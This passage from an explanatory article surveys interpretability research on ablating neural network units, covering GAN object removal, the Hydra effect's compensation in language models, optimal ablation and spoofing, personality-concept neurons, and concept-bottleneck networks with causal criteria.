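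Some objects were harder to remove than others. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units the researchers chose. But tables and chairs became smaller or sparser and rarely disappeared. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs and a bedroom must have windows.

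A simpler explanation may be that many units can draw the same object. One generator had 31 units that matched tables or their parts, and another had 65 for sofas, so removing 20 could leave many in place. In the kitchen generator, some large windows appear while the window unit, number 314, is inactive, so that unit is not necessary for drawing windows. Removing larger sets would help show whether an object remains because many units can draw it or because later layers restore it.

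The clearest comparison with random units came from a test on flawed pictures. People looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose pictures had visible defects. Switching those units off reduced a standard measure of how much the pictures differ from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, but preferred the picture with random units switched off only 49.9% of the time. The researchers measured the difference from real photographs on pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the average picture would improve less.

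### Why ablation can mislead

Ablation can hide a unit's role because of redundancy, but also because later layers can make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred next word, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose the output too. In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less. The model compensated even though its training had not included randomly switching off parts, which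 might have taught it to cope without them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such compensation happens because some later units always counteract an earlier one, and do so less when its signal weakens, rather than because the model reacts to damage. Suppose a unit adds 4 to a model's preference for the answer "true", and a later unit responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 3. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the preference falls by 3 instead of 4. The later unit seems to be making up for the loss, but it is following the same rule as before.

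To test this, they had four language models judge pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, so that one was true and the other false. One or two units in each model accounted for more than half of its preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of these core units' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives each statement the other's activation. They modelled a later unit's contribution $E$ as a straight line:

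$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core units, and a negative $\gamma$ means the later unit opposes them. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core units. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. A unit that compensated only after damage would have shown a flat stretch followed by a rise. However, the study covered one task, and the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common elsewhere.

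Their scale also shows why zero can be a poor choice of replacement. If $m$ is the midpoint of a unit's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the other statement's activation minus the current one, setting the unit to a value $v$ gives a strength of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a unit outputs 6 for the true statement and 4 for the false one. Setting the unit to zero for the true statement gives $\lambda$ = 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5, which goes well past the false statement's normal value. Setting it to zero for the false statement gives +5, which exaggerates the signal for "false". In both cases, turning the unit off sends the later layers an extreme signal instead of no signal.

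Setting a unit to zero is less of a problem in VGG-16, where units normally output zero when they detect nothing. In many transformers, a unit's typical value may be far from zero.

### Other ways to silence a unit

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace a component's output with the constant $a^*$ that changes the model's predictions least:

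$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\bigr]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output when the component is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. The experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences in which it had to name the person receiving something. For the median component, setting it to the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as setting it to zero and 33.0% as much as setting it to its average. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the figures may differ for single units.

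Researchers also use several simpler replacements:

| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The unit's whole output | The network may never see this value in normal use |
| Average over many inputs | Differences between inputs | The average may not suit any particular input |
| Activation from a random input | Information about the current input | It inserts information about another input |
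| Activation from a matched input | The difference between the two inputs | Researchers need suitable pairs |
| Zero within one range of activations | Responses in that range | The range must belong to the concept |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing a unit's activation with an average, or with its activation on another input, keeps whatever is constant across the inputs. This is useful when the unit does general work, such as processing grammar, as well as the task of interest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes the last method in the table, which suits units that respond to different concepts at different strengths.

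*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) swaps activations between inputs in models that answer questions about images. Replacing the activity linked to a concept tests whether that activity is necessary for the answer. Giving the model a plain grey image and restoring only that activity tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer.

A single input can also provide a good control. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used 1,000 puzzle boards, each with two cells that could take only one digit, and set the units tied to one cell to their average activation. General damage would have affected both cells, but the probability of the correct digit for that cell fell by 0.59 while the model's score for the other cell barely changed.

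### Personality units in language models

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) tested whether changing units chosen by concept would change language models' answers. They used 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion. For each trait, they ranked the feed-forward units by how reliably each unit responded more strongly to that trait's statements than to the others.

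They then gave the model a statement about one trait and asked it to name the trait. While it processed the statement, they raised the top 30% of units for a different trait to near their highest values and lowered those for the correct trait to near their lowest. They measured how this affected the model's answer. In a separate test on one layer, they measured how it affected a simple classifier trained to predict the trait from that layer's activations.

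The classifier switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of trials for some traits. The model's own answer switched to the intended trait in about half of trials at best, and it often changed to a third trait instead, most commonly extraversion. Changing units in only one layer had almost no effect on the answer.

Harada and Hamada describe this as a gap between controlling what a model represents and controlling what it does. Part of the gap is expected, because the classifier takes the layer that the researchers changed as its input, so a large change there should alter its output. The model's answer also depends on attention and on all the units they did not change.

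The experiment is weak evidence about individual units. Thirty percent of the feed-forward units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is about 138,000 units. Pushing that many to extreme values could change many answers however the units were labeled, so making the same change to random units would be an important comparison. The answers were also single words classifying a statement, so the study doesn't show whether the "extraversion" units would make a model write like an extravert.

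### Networks with built-in concepts

Some networks are trained to represent each human-labelled concept in a separate slot. Even when the slots match the labels accurately, the network may not use the concepts as expected. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, examined a network that steers one aircraft behind another and has slots for four concepts, such as "climb" and "dive". The network identified the two concepts that apply at any moment with 91% to 98% accuracy, but those two accounted for only 50.0% of the slots' effect on the controls, the share expected if all four mattered equally. In a bird classifier with 97.7% accuracy on 112 attributes, the attributes that were present accounted for 41.6% of the slots' effect.

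Rountree and colleagues propose three criteria that a network should meet if the right concepts cause its output. Let $h(M)$ be the output with all slots filled as normal, $h(0)$ the output with all of them empty, and $d_j$ the change from $h(0)$ when only slot $j$ is filled.

1. *Necessity*: filling the slot of an absent concept as if the concept were present does not change the output.
2. *Sufficiency*: the concepts that are present produce the correct output by themselves, so $h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} d_j$ equals the correct output.
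3. *Independence*: the separate effects add up to the total effect, so $h(M) - h(0) = \sum_j d_j$.

If the output with empty slots is 1 and the two present concepts add 3 and 2, the correct output should be 6. Training a new aircraft network with penalties for violating these criteria raised the share of the effect that came from present concepts to 94.5%. The same design without the penalties reached 88.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the design, which pushes the slots of absent concepts towards zero.

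Experiments with wrong labels in the training data again showed that accuracy is a poor guide to causal role. In one set of aircraft experiments, making 10% of the concept labels wrong lowered the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

However, the absence of a concept may be useful information for a network. The lack of a crest can help identify a bird, just as the lack of a coloured patch affected the skin-lesion classifier's answers. The definition of necessity is also unusual because it concerns absent concepts instead of the loss of present ones. The church generator's door units would not meet this definition, since forcing them on in a wall without a door makes the generator draw one.
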